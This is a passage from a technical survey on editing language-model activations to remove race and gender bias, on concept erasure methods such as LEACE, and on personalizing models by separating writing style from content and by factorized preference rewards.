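Karvonen and Marks edited the four open models: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, and the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-3. To find the directions, they used synthetic prompts from an earlier discrimination study, which combine the same short scenarios with different demographic details. At each layer, they averaged the activations for two groups, such as Black and White people, to get $r_+$ and $r_-$. They divided the difference by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each coordinate, so that coordinates with a lot of unrelated variation would count for less:

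$$u \propto \frac{r_+ - r_-}{\sigma}, \qquad \lVert u \rVert = 1.$$

The target reading is the midpoint between the two groups,

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(u \cdot r_+ + u \cdot r_-\right).$$

While the model processes a résumé, the edit moves the readings for race and gender to their midpoints, at every token and in every layer:

$$h' = h - \sum_{d \,\in\, \{\text{race, gender}\}} (u_d \cdot h - b_d)\,u_d.$$

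With $b_d = 0$, this would be directional ablation, which Yan and colleagues applied to film recommendations with several cues present. Using the midpoint instead of zero matters when both groups' readings are far from zero. If they average 8 and 6, ablation moves both to 0, a value that may never occur in ordinary text, whereas the affine edit moves both to 7. In preliminary tests, ablation damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers.

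The formula reaches both midpoints exactly only if the two directions are perpendicular, because otherwise correcting one reading also shifts the other.

### Smaller gaps, with side effects

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all of them. When the résumés had no names and signaled race only through membership of a college's alumni network, models favored candidates from two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, over candidates from two predominantly White ones, Georgetown and Emory. The edit removed most of this preference, even though its directions came from different texts that signaled race more directly.

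Karvonen and Marks regard this transfer as their best evidence that the models inferred race from the college. An explanation that assumes less is that the word "Howard" shifts activations along the race direction by association, without the model forming any belief about the candidate. In either case, activations along that direction were affecting the decision.

The table shows the loss in general ability, measured by MMLU accuracy, and the average interview rate in the realistic setting. All figures are percentages.

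| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 | 79.8 | 39.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3 | 76.2 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 | 67.0 |

In the simple setting, where the models had little bias to correct, interview rates changed by at most 1.8 points. Karvonen and Marks say the larger changes in the realistic setting come mainly from correcting bias. Correcting bias can't explain the whole change for Gemma-3 12B. Raising one group's rate by 12 points to match the other's would increase the average by 6 points, and a gender gap of the same size could add another 6. The average rose by 13.5 points, so the edit probably also made the model more lenient.

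Equal interview rates don't show that the model still evaluates experience and skills as it did before. A model that picked candidates at random would also have no racial gap. RAVEL's Iso score is designed to detect this kind of side effect, and it would be easy to run a similar check here by comparing which résumés the model accepts before and after the edit.

### Erasure and its guarantee

Karvonen and Marks wanted to change a model's decisions, and they say their edit need not erase everything the model represents about race or gender. Research on concept erasure has the more ambitious goal of making an attribute undetectable. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute and then projects the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of directions perpendicular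 to its weights. That classifier can no longer predict the attribute, but a new one often can by using another direction. INLP therefore repeats both steps until new classifiers fail.

Each round removes one dimension when the attribute has two values, and the original gender experiments used 35 rounds. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection that removed the direction between the two groups' averages hid gender about as well and changed the similarities between other words less.

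Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explain in *LEACE* why one projection can be enough. They prove that linear predictors of an attribute can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average activation. Equal averages are sufficient because, under a convex loss such as the logistic loss used to train most probes, replacing each activation with its group's average never increases a linear predictor's average loss. If the averages are equal, this replacement gives the predictor the same input for everyone, so it can only make a constant guess.

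Many edits equalize the averages. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

Here $W$ is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. $P$ projects onto the whitened directions that correlate with the attribute, and $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening. The formula can be computed from averages and covariances alone, without training a classifier.

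Karvonen and Marks's edit doesn't meet this condition, because dividing by $\sigma$ changes the direction so that it no longer matches the difference between the group averages. For example, if the averages differ by $(2, 1)$ and the standard deviations are 2 and 1, the scaled difference is $(1, 1)$. Removing that direction leaves a difference of $(0.5, -0.5)$, which a linear probe can detect. The small gaps in interview rates suggest that the models made little use of the remaining difference.

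### The price of correlation

Let gender $z$ be $+1$ for men and $-1$ for women, and let seniority $s$ be $+1$ for senior candidates and $-1$ for junior ones. Half the candidates are men and half are senior. The correlation between $z$ and $s$ is 0.5, so 75% of men and 25% of women are senior. The activation is $(z, s)$, with each factor in its own coordinate.

The covariance of the activation with gender is $(1, 0.5)$. LEACE subtracts $z$ times this vector, which leaves

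$$r(z, s) = (0,\; s - 0.5z).$$

The variance of the seniority coordinate falls from 1 to $1 + 0.25 - 0.5 = 0.75$. The average squared change to the activation is $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$. Projecting along the line between the group averages would also make those averages equal, but with an average squared change of 1.4.

| Candidate | Share of all candidates | Seniority coordinate before | Seniority coordinate after |
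|---|---|---|---|
| Senior man | 37.5% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Junior man | 12.5% | −1 | −1.5 |
| Senior woman | 12.5% | 1 | 1.5 |
| Junior woman | 37.5% | −1 | −0.5 |

Men and women now both average 0, as the guarantee requires. But at the same level of seniority, women score 1 point higher than men. A model that ranked candidates by this coordinate would favor a woman over a man with the same résumé, although the two had the same score on the original coordinate. The paired test that Karvonen and Marks used would detect this bias, which LEACE created.

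Their directions should avoid this problem, because the synthetic prompts combine the same scenarios with both genders. If seniority is balanced across the groups, the averages differ only in the first coordinate, and the edit gives $(0, s)$. This preserves seniority and passes the paired test, but it doesn't erase gender, since guessing "man" for every senior candidate is right 75% of the time.

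Every method of fully erasing gender also loses information about seniority, because the two are correlated. If the edited activation is independent of gender, any prediction of seniority from it must label equal shares of men and women as senior. But 75% of the men and 25% of the women are actually senior, so the prediction is wrong for at least a quarter of candidates, whereas the original activation allowed perfect predictions. The same problem arises with any correlated factors, even if the model stores them in perpendicular directions.

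In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for a sensitive attribute that is associated with the label a task needs, such as seniority. An edit that keeps a linear signal for the task can equalize the attribute's group averages over the whole population or within each task group, but not both. They propose a variant of LEACE that equalizes them within task groups. In the hiring example, this variant gives $(0.5s, s)$, which preserves seniority and contains no further information about gender.

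Giving men and women the same average score requires ordinary LEACE, while giving equally senior men and women the same score requires the variant. Anyone who uses the variant has to accept that seniority itself is evidence of gender.

### What survives erasure

The example also shows that the linear guarantee is narrow. The four values in the last column of the table are all different, so a nonlinear classifier can recover gender perfectly from the one remaining number. Even a simple threshold that guesses "man" for every value above 0 is right for 75% of candidates, which is better than chance. This is possible because the guarantee covers only convex losses, and the error rate is not convex.

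In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested whether a range of nonlinear classifiers could recover gender or race from language models' text embeddings after erasure with INLP and several nonlinear methods. Even after the best of these methods, the classifiers could detect gender or race at 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, depending on the dataset. Their method, Obliviator, reduced detection to about chance by repeatedly retraining an encoder to reduce a measure of dependence that also captures nonlinear relationships.

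Full erasure can remove a lot of useful information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) compared how well methods preserve the ability to predict people's professions from short biographies after erasing gender. On embeddings from the small model BERT, with gender predictable only at near-chance accuracy, Obliviator kept 56% accuracy on profession, or 61% when it could use the profession labels. The paper's own method kept about 74%. It trains an autoencoder to reconstruct the original embedding from the erased version plus the gender label, so training favors an erased version that retains everything except gender. On embeddings from a Llama model, this method kept about 81% accuracy on profession, but gender could still be predicted with 63% accuracy.

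Part of this loss in accuracy comes from the model and part from the population. Akbari and colleagues found that the loss was mild for embeddings from the larger DeepSeek model when Obliviator had the profession labels. They suggest that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, not necessarily a real-world link. In another test, the trade-off got worse when tweets in African-American English made up 80% of the happy examples and 20% of the sad ones. They attribute this to the skewed sample's effect on the eraser. But with that split and equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, full independence from dialect would limit sentiment accuracy to 70% even for a perfect eraser, by the same argument as in the hiring example.

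A second limit is that later layers may rebuild the attribute. If an edit leaves only $s - 0.5z$, the next layer's nonlinear functions could compute $z$ from what remains and write $z$ back into the residual stream. Later layers can also retrieve information from tokens that the edit missed, such as a pronoun near the end of a résumé. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) provides some evidence of this. When the researchers stopped the surrounding words from attending to a name, the model often failed to copy the name exactly but still referred to the right entity, using only the name's own tokens. *Certified, Not Explained* (2026) describes how, in image models, content that one block masks incompletely can travel through the residual path and leak in a later block.

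Neither paper tests the erasure of a person's attributes. A direct test would erase race at one layer and then train probes at every later layer to see whether it can be read again. To guard against later layers rebuilding what was erased, Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE at each layer, and Karvonen and Marks edit every layer and every token. Repeated editing removes what has become linearly readable by each layer's output, but a nonlinear step within a layer can still use what remains.

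A model can also retain information that its unchanged outputs don't reveal, as Tripathy and Buckmann found for mortgage decisions. Karvonen and Marks saw hints of the same thing in an exploratory analysis, where features related to race or gender appeared to influence decisions in the later layers even when the written reasoning mentioned neither. They caution that they tried few models and could have done the analysis in many ways.

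He and colleagues show how an audit of the activations themselves can miss an attribute. They used embeddings of chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube. The two are strongly associated. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. But across all patients, an attacker using only the embeddings did worse at detecting tubes than someone who knew only the diagnosis, which would wrongly suggest that the embeddings reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis. A hiring audit could fail in the same way if it looked for gender among all candidates at once instead of among those with similar experience.

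### Removing identity from the text

An alternative is to remove the attribute before the model reads it. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) developed this approach for users who state their identity and then ask a factual question. The approach needs no access to activations, so it also works with commercial models.

The method has three stages:

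1. A program finds explicit demographic expressions in the prompt, and a language model judges whether removing each one would change the information needed for the answer. In one example, a user mentions being in high school and then asks which sign marks the covenant for Jewish men. The user's schooling is irrelevant, but "Jewish" is essential.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt without the irrelevant expressions, and the main model answers the rewritten version.
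3. Optionally, a model adapts the tone or reading level of the answer to the user. A check compares the meaning with the neutral answer, which replaces the adapted one if they differ.

Zhang and colleagues chose this design after an experiment with Llama-3.3-70B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They added one of 18 identities to each prompt, such as "I am Muslim" or "I am unemployed". The model's accuracy differed by up to 3.8 percentage points between identities. The accuracy of probes that distinguish true answers from false ones stayed at 86% to 87% for every identity. Relative to their averages, the model's accuracy varied more than three times as much as the probes' (1.12% compared with 0.33%).

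They conclude that identity affects which answer the model expresses more than it affects what the model knows. The result fits that explanation, but the probe score is an average over the ten best attention heads, and averaging reduces variation. The experiment also doesn't show where identity enters the process that selects an answer.

Zhang and colleagues measured bias as the distance between each identity's score and the average over all identities. The table gives the mean distance in percentage points, averaged over Llama-3.3-70B, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B. The middle column shows the results with a system prompt that told the model not to use the user's identity.

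| Test | No protection | Instruction | Identity removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (factual accuracy) | 1.09 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 1.79 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| StrongReject (refusing harmful requests) | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

The paper calculates an average reduction of 77%, but most of the original differences were small. The main exception is gpt-oss on MMLU-Pro, where the distance fell from 4.48 to 0.25. As in the hiring experiments, the instruction was less reliable, and it increased the differences on StrongReject. Removing identity barely affected quality. Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA was 80.5% after removal, compared with 80.3% for prompts that never mentioned an identity.

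If every rewrite were perfect, all 18 identities would lead to the same question and nearly all the variation would disappear. In a manual check of 500 rewrites, 98.8% matched human judgment. In one error, the rewrite removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. In another, it kept "full-time worker" because the question was about working hours.

On a résumé, this method would delete the name and pronouns. That is more thorough than linear erasure in one respect, because no later layer can recover a word the model never read. But Zhang and colleagues designed it only for explicit statements of identity and leave implicit cues to future work. Membership of the Howard alumni network would probably remain, and deleting it would also delete a relevant qualification. The activation edit reduced the effect of this cue without anyone having to list it in advance.

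## Separating a user's writing style from content

Someone who has a model draft her emails probably wants them to sound like her, but not to keep repeating the subjects of her old emails. The model has to learn her style from past texts in which style and subject matter occur together.

### Subtracting a neutral answer

*Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced StyleVector, which stores a user's style as a single steering vector. The method starts from pairs of a prompt $x_i$ and the text $y_i$ that the user wrote for it, such as an article and its headline.

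1. A general model (GPT-3.5 in the main experiments) answers each past prompt without seeing anything the user wrote. Its answer $\hat y_i$ serves as the neutral version.
2. Llama-2-7B-Chat reads each prompt followed by the user's text, and then the same prompt followed by the neutral text. StyleVector takes the activation at the last token in both cases, subtracts one from the other, and averages over the user's $n$ past texts:

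$$s_u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h(x_i, y_i) - h(x_i, \hat y_i)\right].$$

3. When the user makes a new request, StyleVector adds $\alpha s_u$ to the activation at the same layer for every token that the model writes.

The tests covered headlines, paper titles, abstracts, tweets, product reviews and Reddit posts. Zhang and colleagues scored each output by how closely its words matched what the user had written. Personalization raised the scores by about 8% on average. The gain on one measure, ROUGE-L, which rewards long sequences of shared words, ranged from 0.2% for abstracts to 26% for paper titles. A negative $\alpha$ lowered the scores below those of the unpersonalized model. The vector takes up about 0.01 megabytes per user, compared with 17 megabytes for a set of fine-tuned weights.

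One example suggests that the vector carries some formatting habits. A user who wrote about child safety often put a colon in the middle of a headline, and with StyleVector the model wrote "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents". After the researchers had GPT rewrite the user's old headlines without colons and recomputed the vector, the model wrote "5 Tips to Keep Your Teen Safe Online". This is a sensible test because the rewriting was meant to change only the form of the headlines, but the paper shows it for a single user.

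### What else the difference contains

The subtraction isolates style only if the two texts differ in nothing else. Suppose, as a simplification, that style and content add up in the activation. Each difference is then

$$(s_{\text{user}} - s_{\text{GPT}}) + (c_{\text{user},i} - c_{\text{GPT},i}),$$

where $s$ stands for style and $c$ for content. StyleVector assumes that the content terms cancel, either within each pair or on average.

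A columnist might write about local transport, for example. For an article about a new bus lane, the general model suggests "Council Approves New Bus Lane on Mill Road", while her own headline was "Another Bus Lane Nobody Asked For". Both headlines share a topic, so it largely cancels when the representation of one is subtracted from that of the other. The difference still contains her mocking tone, which is style, and her opposition to the bus lane, which is an opinion. If she opposes the council in most of her headlines, averaging over more of them won't remove this opposition. The resulting vector may then make a headline about a cycle path hostile, even if she likes cycle paths.

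Topic can enter a user's vector in the same way if she keeps mentioning something that the prompts don't, such as the cost to taxpayers. This may have happened in one of Zhang and colleagues' clusters of similar users, which they describe as sharing a habit of joining parts of a headline with dashes. All six headlines they show from it, by three different users, are about American politics, so these users' vectors may be similar partly because of the subject.

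Subtracting $s_{\text{GPT}}$ creates a separate problem. GPT-3.5 has its own writing habits, so the subtraction gives every user's vector a shared component that points away from GPT-3.5's style. This component could improve the scores for all users without capturing what distinguishes one user from another.

The paper's probing experiment doesn't rule this out. For each user, a linear classifier trained on the model's activations separated the user's texts from neutral ones written by GPT-3.5, with an AUC above 0.85 at every layer (0.5 is chance). This shows that the activations distinguish human writing from GPT-3.5's, but not that they distinguish one user from another. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their separation of style from content may not be optimal, and that a single vector may mix habits of vocabulary, sentence structure and organization.

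### Sparse features in GLASS

In *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that StyleVector keeps too much content. Their method, GLASS, builds a global vector for the user's general style and several local vectors for different kinds of writing.

To compute the global vector, GLASS runs Llama-3-8B on the user's past texts and uses a sparse autoencoder to convert each token's activation into features. It then averages the features over all $N$ tokens and converts the average back into an activation. The idea is that sparse features separate style from content better than raw activations do, and that averaging preserves recurring habits while reducing the influence of each text's subject.

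For the local vectors, GLASS groups the user's past prompts by their vocabulary. Within each group, it compares two runs of the model on the same prompt. In the first run, the model receives examples of the user's writing and then the user's real answer. In the second, it receives examples from random other users and generates its own answer. The group's local vector is the average difference in activations between the two runs. For a new request, GLASS adds the global vector and the local vector of the nearest group, at different layers.

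It is not obvious that the global vector contains less content, because GLASS never selects the features that represent style. If $f_j$ are the features at token $j$ and $\hat h_j = W f_j + b$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation $h_j$, then

$$v_{\text{global}} = W\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_j f_j\right) + b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \hat h_j.$$

The global vector is therefore the average reconstructed activation, which differs from the average activation only by the autoencoder's average reconstruction error. A user who always writes about politics would still have political features in this average. The local vectors have a different weakness, which is that the examples from other users can be about anything, so the two runs may differ in topic as well as author.

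The table gives ROUGE-L scores for two of the four tasks, including an ablation in which the researchers left out one kind of vector at a time.

| Method | News headlines | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.131 | 0.388 |
| StyleVector | 0.152 | 0.394 |
| GLASS | 0.164 | 0.430 |
| GLASS without the global vector | 0.138 | 0.390 |
| GLASS without the local vectors | 0.155 | 0.410 |

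Removing the global vector eliminates most of the gain. Chen and colleagues take this as support for the autoencoder, but the ablation removes the whole vector, not just the autoencoder. A more relevant comparison, on paper titles, shows that the autoencoder does help. ROUGE-L was 0.406 with the autoencoder and 0.383 when a plain average of the activations replaced the sparse features. By the formula above, the two vectors differ only by the reconstruction error, and Chen and colleagues don't test whether that error is mainly content.

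The main evidence for separation is an experiment on headlines in which Chen and colleagues altered the histories so that the positive and negative samples differed greatly in length or topic, then measured how far ROUGE-L fell. Under both changes, it fell less with autoencoder features than with conventional steering vectors. This is encouraging, because the score should fall more if a vector contains a lot of topic information and the topics change. But a stable score can have other causes. For example, the score would also be stable if the vector had no effect. A more direct test would build a vector from a user's political headlines, apply it to articles about cooking, and count how often politics appears.

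The researchers also varied the number of past texts. GLASS's ROUGE-L score was 0.158 with one text, 0.164 with five and 0.162 with ten. With only one text, averaging can't reduce the influence of its subject matter on the vector, yet the score was nearly as high. Either content in the vector does little harm on this task or ROUGE-L doesn't detect the harm.

GPT-5's ratings of the outputs support the same conclusion. It rated consistency of style and personalized content, meaning the choice of what to include and emphasize, on a five-point scale. GLASS beat StyleVector on both in all four tasks, by 0.15 to 0.20 points for style and by 0.18 to 0.23 for content. If GLASS worked by removing content, we would expect the gain to be mostly in style. GPT-5's overall preference for an output may have raised its ratings on every criterion. Still, in one example, the paper praises GLASS for keeping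 a mathematician's preferred term, "Projected Subgradient", in a title. The term names a method, so it is at least partly content. Overall, GLASS scores better than StyleVector, but the experiments don't establish that it does so by separating style from content.

### Style embeddings

Another approach is to train a separate model to represent only style. Early versions, which predate current language models, trained one network to encode the text and another, the adversary, to predict an unwanted attribute from the encoding. The encoder learned to make the adversary's predictions fail, but new classifiers trained afterwards could often recover the attribute.

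Kantharuban, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *IDIOLEX*, use no adversary. They trained encoders for Spanish and Arabic on Reddit comments from regional communities, so that sentences in a similar style or dialect would have similar embeddings. The training signal is how closely two sentences are related. Sentences from the same comment get a rank of 3, those by the same author 2, those from the same regional community 1, and the rest 0. For an anchor sentence and two others, $i$ and $j$, the loss is

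$$\max\left(0,\; \lambda - (r_i - r_j)(s_i - s_j)\right),$$

where $r$ is the rank relative to the anchor and $s$ is the cosine between the embeddings. If $i$ is by the anchor's author and $j$ is from another community, then $r_i - r_j = 2$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is zero once $s_i$ exceeds $s_j$ by 0.25.

An encoder could do well on this loss by detecting the topic, because two sentences from the same comment are usually about the same thing. The pressure to represent form rather than meaning comes mainly from a later stage of training. GPT-5 mini labelled each sentence with the linguistic features it contained, using a list taken from textbooks on dialects. The encoder then learned to predict these features and to place sentences that shared them close together.

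To see how much meaning remained in IDIOLEX embeddings, Kantharuban and colleagues compared the similarity of sentence pairs under IDIOLEX with their similarity under an embedding model designed to capture meaning. The correlation was 0.09 for Spanish and 0.19 for Arabic, or about 1% and 4% of the variance. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a double negative, for example, can occur only in a sentence that negates something. But the low correlations are limited evidence that little meaning remained, because most random pairs are unrelated and the few with closely related meanings hardly affect the result. A probe might also recover the topic from the embeddings even if the two similarity scores were uncorrelated.

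A second test held meaning constant by using translations of the same sentences into 25 Arabic city dialects and Modern Standard Arabic. The embeddings were most similar for cities in the same country, less similar for cities in the same dialect region, and least similar across regions. Differences in meaning can't explain this pattern, so IDIOLEX captures form. In RAVEL's terms, this resembles a high Cause score. A test corresponding to Iso would keep the author or dialect fixed, change the meaning, and check that the embedding stays the same.

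The encoder also helped to identify who wrote Spanish texts from a domain absent from the training data. It was right 31% of the time with only a classifier added, and 38% with further training and word frequencies. A method based on the embeddings designed for meaning reached 27%, so either those embeddings contain some style or the method benefits from what each author tends to write about. Kantharuban and colleagues "do not claim complete disentanglement" and describe the result as a shift of emphasis towards form.

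The embeddings can also shape a language model's own activations. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write in Arabic dialects, with an extra loss that pushed a learned projection of its activations toward the IDIOLEX embedding of the correct answer. For Moroccan Arabic, the dialect score was 0.60, compared with 0.57 after ordinary fine-tuning, and the translation score rose from 22.0 to 27.0. The extra loss makes style information easier to read from the activations but does not confine it to a separate subspace.

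### Replacing one user with another

A method can improve a user's scores without learning anything about that user. For example, any past headline, whoever wrote it, shows the model what a headline looks like. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the benefit of personalization does not depend on whose records are used in *Less Is Personal*. Their method puts selected records from the user's past in the prompt instead of steering the activations, but the same question applies to both approaches.

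They measured the benefit of a profile $S$ by how much it raised the log-probability of the text $y$ that the user really produced, per token:

$$g(S) = \frac{1}{|y|}\left[\log p(y \mid x, S) - \log p(y \mid x)\right].$$

They then replaced the user's records with other people's. For the matched replacements, they chose records from the same task with similar content, length and relevance to the current request, but ignored what the other person had written or decided in response.

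| Records in the profile | Gain per token | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.041 | 100% |
| Other users', matched on content | 0.024 | 59% |
| Other users', chosen at random | 0.012 | 29% |
| Whole profile swapped | 0.005 | 12% |

A gain of 0.041 means that the model assigned each token about a 4% higher probability. With matched records from other users, the gain was 0.024, so about 59% of the original gain was not specific to the user. With random replacements, about 29% of the gain remained, so that much was available from almost anyone's records. Matching the content added another 29%, and the remaining 41% depended on the records being the user's own.

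These shares are somewhat uncertain. Suitable matches existed for only 87.5% of the records. In training, the method evaluates each record by replacing only that record in the profile. If this test did the same, the user's other records still contributed to the 0.024, and less than 59% of the gain was truly nonspecific. The procedure used to select the profiles also favors user-specific records, so an ordinary selection of past texts might show a smaller personal share.

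The personal share also includes opinions and interests, not just style. The six tasks include rating products and tagging films, where a user's records reveal both. Even when two writers write headlines for articles with matching content, they may express different opinions, so the columnist's opposition to bus lanes would count as specific to her.

Neither the StyleVector paper nor the GLASS paper reports what happens when the model uses another user's vector. For StyleVector, that test would show how much of the 8% comes from moving away from GPT-3.5's style in general. The best replacement would be the vector of someone who writes about the same subjects, since a random user's vector might do worse only because it reflects different topics.

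### Recognizing users across conversations

If a representation captures a user's lasting habits, it should help recognize the same person in a different conversation. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested this with written descriptions of users instead of vectors. They trained a small model to read a conversation and describe the user so that another model could imitate that person. Each description covers the task and, separately, the user's behavior, such as how they word requests and react to answers.

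The test involved 147 people with at least two conversations each. GPT-5.4 mini received one conversation and had to pick another by the same person from four candidates, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Its accuracy was 44% with the full conversations. With only the behavior descriptions, its accuracy was 39% before the small model was trained and 51% after.

All three results are well above chance, so people leave recognizable traces. With 147 users, however, the difference between 44% and 51% is only ten people. The wrong candidates also came from randomly chosen users and weren't matched by topic, so someone who asked about the same software project twice would be easy to recognize whatever their style. The behavior descriptions are supposed to leave out the task, which makes the 51% somewhat better evidence of habits than the 44%, but a description can still hint at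 the subject. A stricter test would use wrong candidates with the same topic as the correct one.

Mehri and colleagues also measured how well a model could imitate a user on a task when given a behavior description from a different conversation. A description of a random other person made the imitation considerably more faithful than the task alone did. A description of the right person improved it only modestly further.

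## Splitting preferences into shared dimensions and personal weights

Most of the methods so far search for a user's influence inside a model that has mixed it with everything else. A reward model, which scores how good a response is, can instead keep the user separate by design. It computes the same features of a response for everyone, and each user has a personal weight for each feature. The score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ for user $u$ is their inner product:

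$$r_u(x, y) = w_u^\top \phi(x, y) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x, y).$$

One feature might be high for brief responses and another for formal ones. Someone who likes brevity and dislikes formality would have a positive weight on the first feature and a negative weight on the second.

These models usually learn from comparisons, because people find it easier to choose between two responses than to score them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that user $u$ prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

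$$\sigma\!\left(w_u^\top\left[\phi(x, y_1) - \phi(x, y_2)\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score for every user. If half the users prefer formal answers and half prefer casual ones, it learns to score both about equally.

### Learning the features, then the user

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduced PReF, a method that arranges the training data in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. Each entry records which response the user chose. If PReF's model is right, the log-odds of these choices are the product of a matrix of weights and a matrix of features.

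Both matrices are unknown, and training them together from a random start gave unstable results. PReF therefore begins with a singular value decomposition, which finds the low-rank product closest to the table. It then trains a network to predict the resulting features from the text, and adjusts the network and the personal weights together to make the observed choices more likely. A penalty on the squared size of the personal weights keeps them from growing too large.

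For a new user, the features stay fixed and only the weights remain to be found. This is ordinary logistic regression, which has no misleading local optima. PReF also chooses which questions to ask. Let $\delta_s$ be the difference in features between the two responses in question $s$, and let

$$H = \sum_s \sigma'(w^\top \delta_s)\,\delta_s \delta_s^\top + \beta I.$$

$H$ is large in directions that earlier questions covered well, so PReF next selects the pair of answers that maximizes $\delta^\top H^{-1} \delta$. If a user has only compared long answers with short ones, the next pair will differ in something else, such as formality. With 15 questions chosen this way, PReF predicted preferences as well as it did with more than 40 random ones.

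PReF used eight features on a dataset of simulated users with known traits, and six on PRISM, where adding more brought little improvement. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) use the same inner product but require each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, so each user's reward function is a weighted average of the same basic reward functions. They choose the number of basic functions, between 2 and 50, by testing on held-out data. Each basic function is linear in an embedding of 4,096 numbers from an existing reward model, so adding one requires only 4,096 more parameters and one more weight per user.

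### Results against a single shared model

With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF predicted preferences with an AUC 10% to 15% higher than a shared model's. However, language models simulated the users in both datasets. PReF needs many people to judge the same responses, which PRISM's real participants had not done, so Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate the participants' choices from their profiles.

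They also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, using features learned from the simulated users. After 15 comparisons each, the volunteers preferred the personalized answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. The personalized answers were revisions of the default ones, and the evaluation did not include revisions chosen for other people, so some of the preference may be for revised answers in general.

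Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) could not consistently reproduce LoRe's advantage, which makes LoRe's results harder to interpret. They reran it alongside their own method, VRF, in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. The table shows the percentage of the time each model predicted the preferred response, averaged over users seen in training and new users. PersonalLLM simulates each user as a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, and TL;DR contains human judgments of Reddit post summaries.

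| Data | Shared model, Bose and colleagues | LoRe, Bose and colleagues | Shared model, Lee and colleagues | LoRe, Lee and colleagues | VRF, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 86.4 | 93.8 | 90.4 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| PersonalLLM, least diverse users | 93.2 | 96.0 | 94.7 | 92.6 | 96.6 |
| TL;DR, 150 training examples per user | 63.7 | 66.5 | 60.9 | 61.7 | 62.9 |
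| PRISM | 62.5 | 71.0 | 60.1 | 60.0 | 61.8 |

In the original experiments, LoRe beat the shared model everywhere, by up to 8.5 points. In the rerun, it lost to the shared model on PersonalLLM, tied on PRISM and won slightly on TL;DR. The two papers used different base models. Bose and colleagues trained a linear layer on fixed embeddings, while Lee and colleagues retrained all of a small language model. On PersonalLLM, retraining produced a better shared model, which leaves less room for personal weights to improve on it. A better shared model doesn't explain the PRISM result, because there the shared model got slightly worse and LoRe still lost its advantage. The original PRISM result is also surprising, since LoRe had only about four comparisons from each new user.

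Personal weights can also make predictions less accurate than a shared model's if they are estimated badly. In the rerun of PReF on the most diverse PersonalLLM users, accuracy was 94.4% for users it had trained on but 81.1% for new users, well below the shared model's 90.5%. The new users supplied only nine comparisons.

PersonalLLM also leaves little room for personalization. Even for its most diverse users, who each roughly follow one of the ten reward models, a model that ignores the user picks the preferred response about 90% of the time. Each comparison pairs the user's favorite and least favorite of eight responses, and the ten reward models probably agree about many such pairs.

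### The same scores from different axes

Even a perfect predictor of preferences would not tell us what its features mean. Suppose that the first feature measures brevity and the second formality. A response has $\phi = (2, 1)$ and a user has $w = (1, 0.5)$, so the score is $2 + 0.5 = 2.5$. Now rotate both vectors with

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The features become $(0.4, 2.2)$ and the weights $(0.2, 1.1)$. The score is $0.08 + 2.42 = 2.5$, as before. A second response with $\phi = (1, 0)$ becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$ and scores 1 in both versions. The model therefore still predicts an 82% chance that the user prefers the first response, since $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$.

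If we rotate every response and every user in this way, the predictions stay the same, so we can't tell from any amount of preference data which version has brevity as its first axis. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that this holds for any invertible change of axes, and Park and colleagues noted the same for a language model's final scores.

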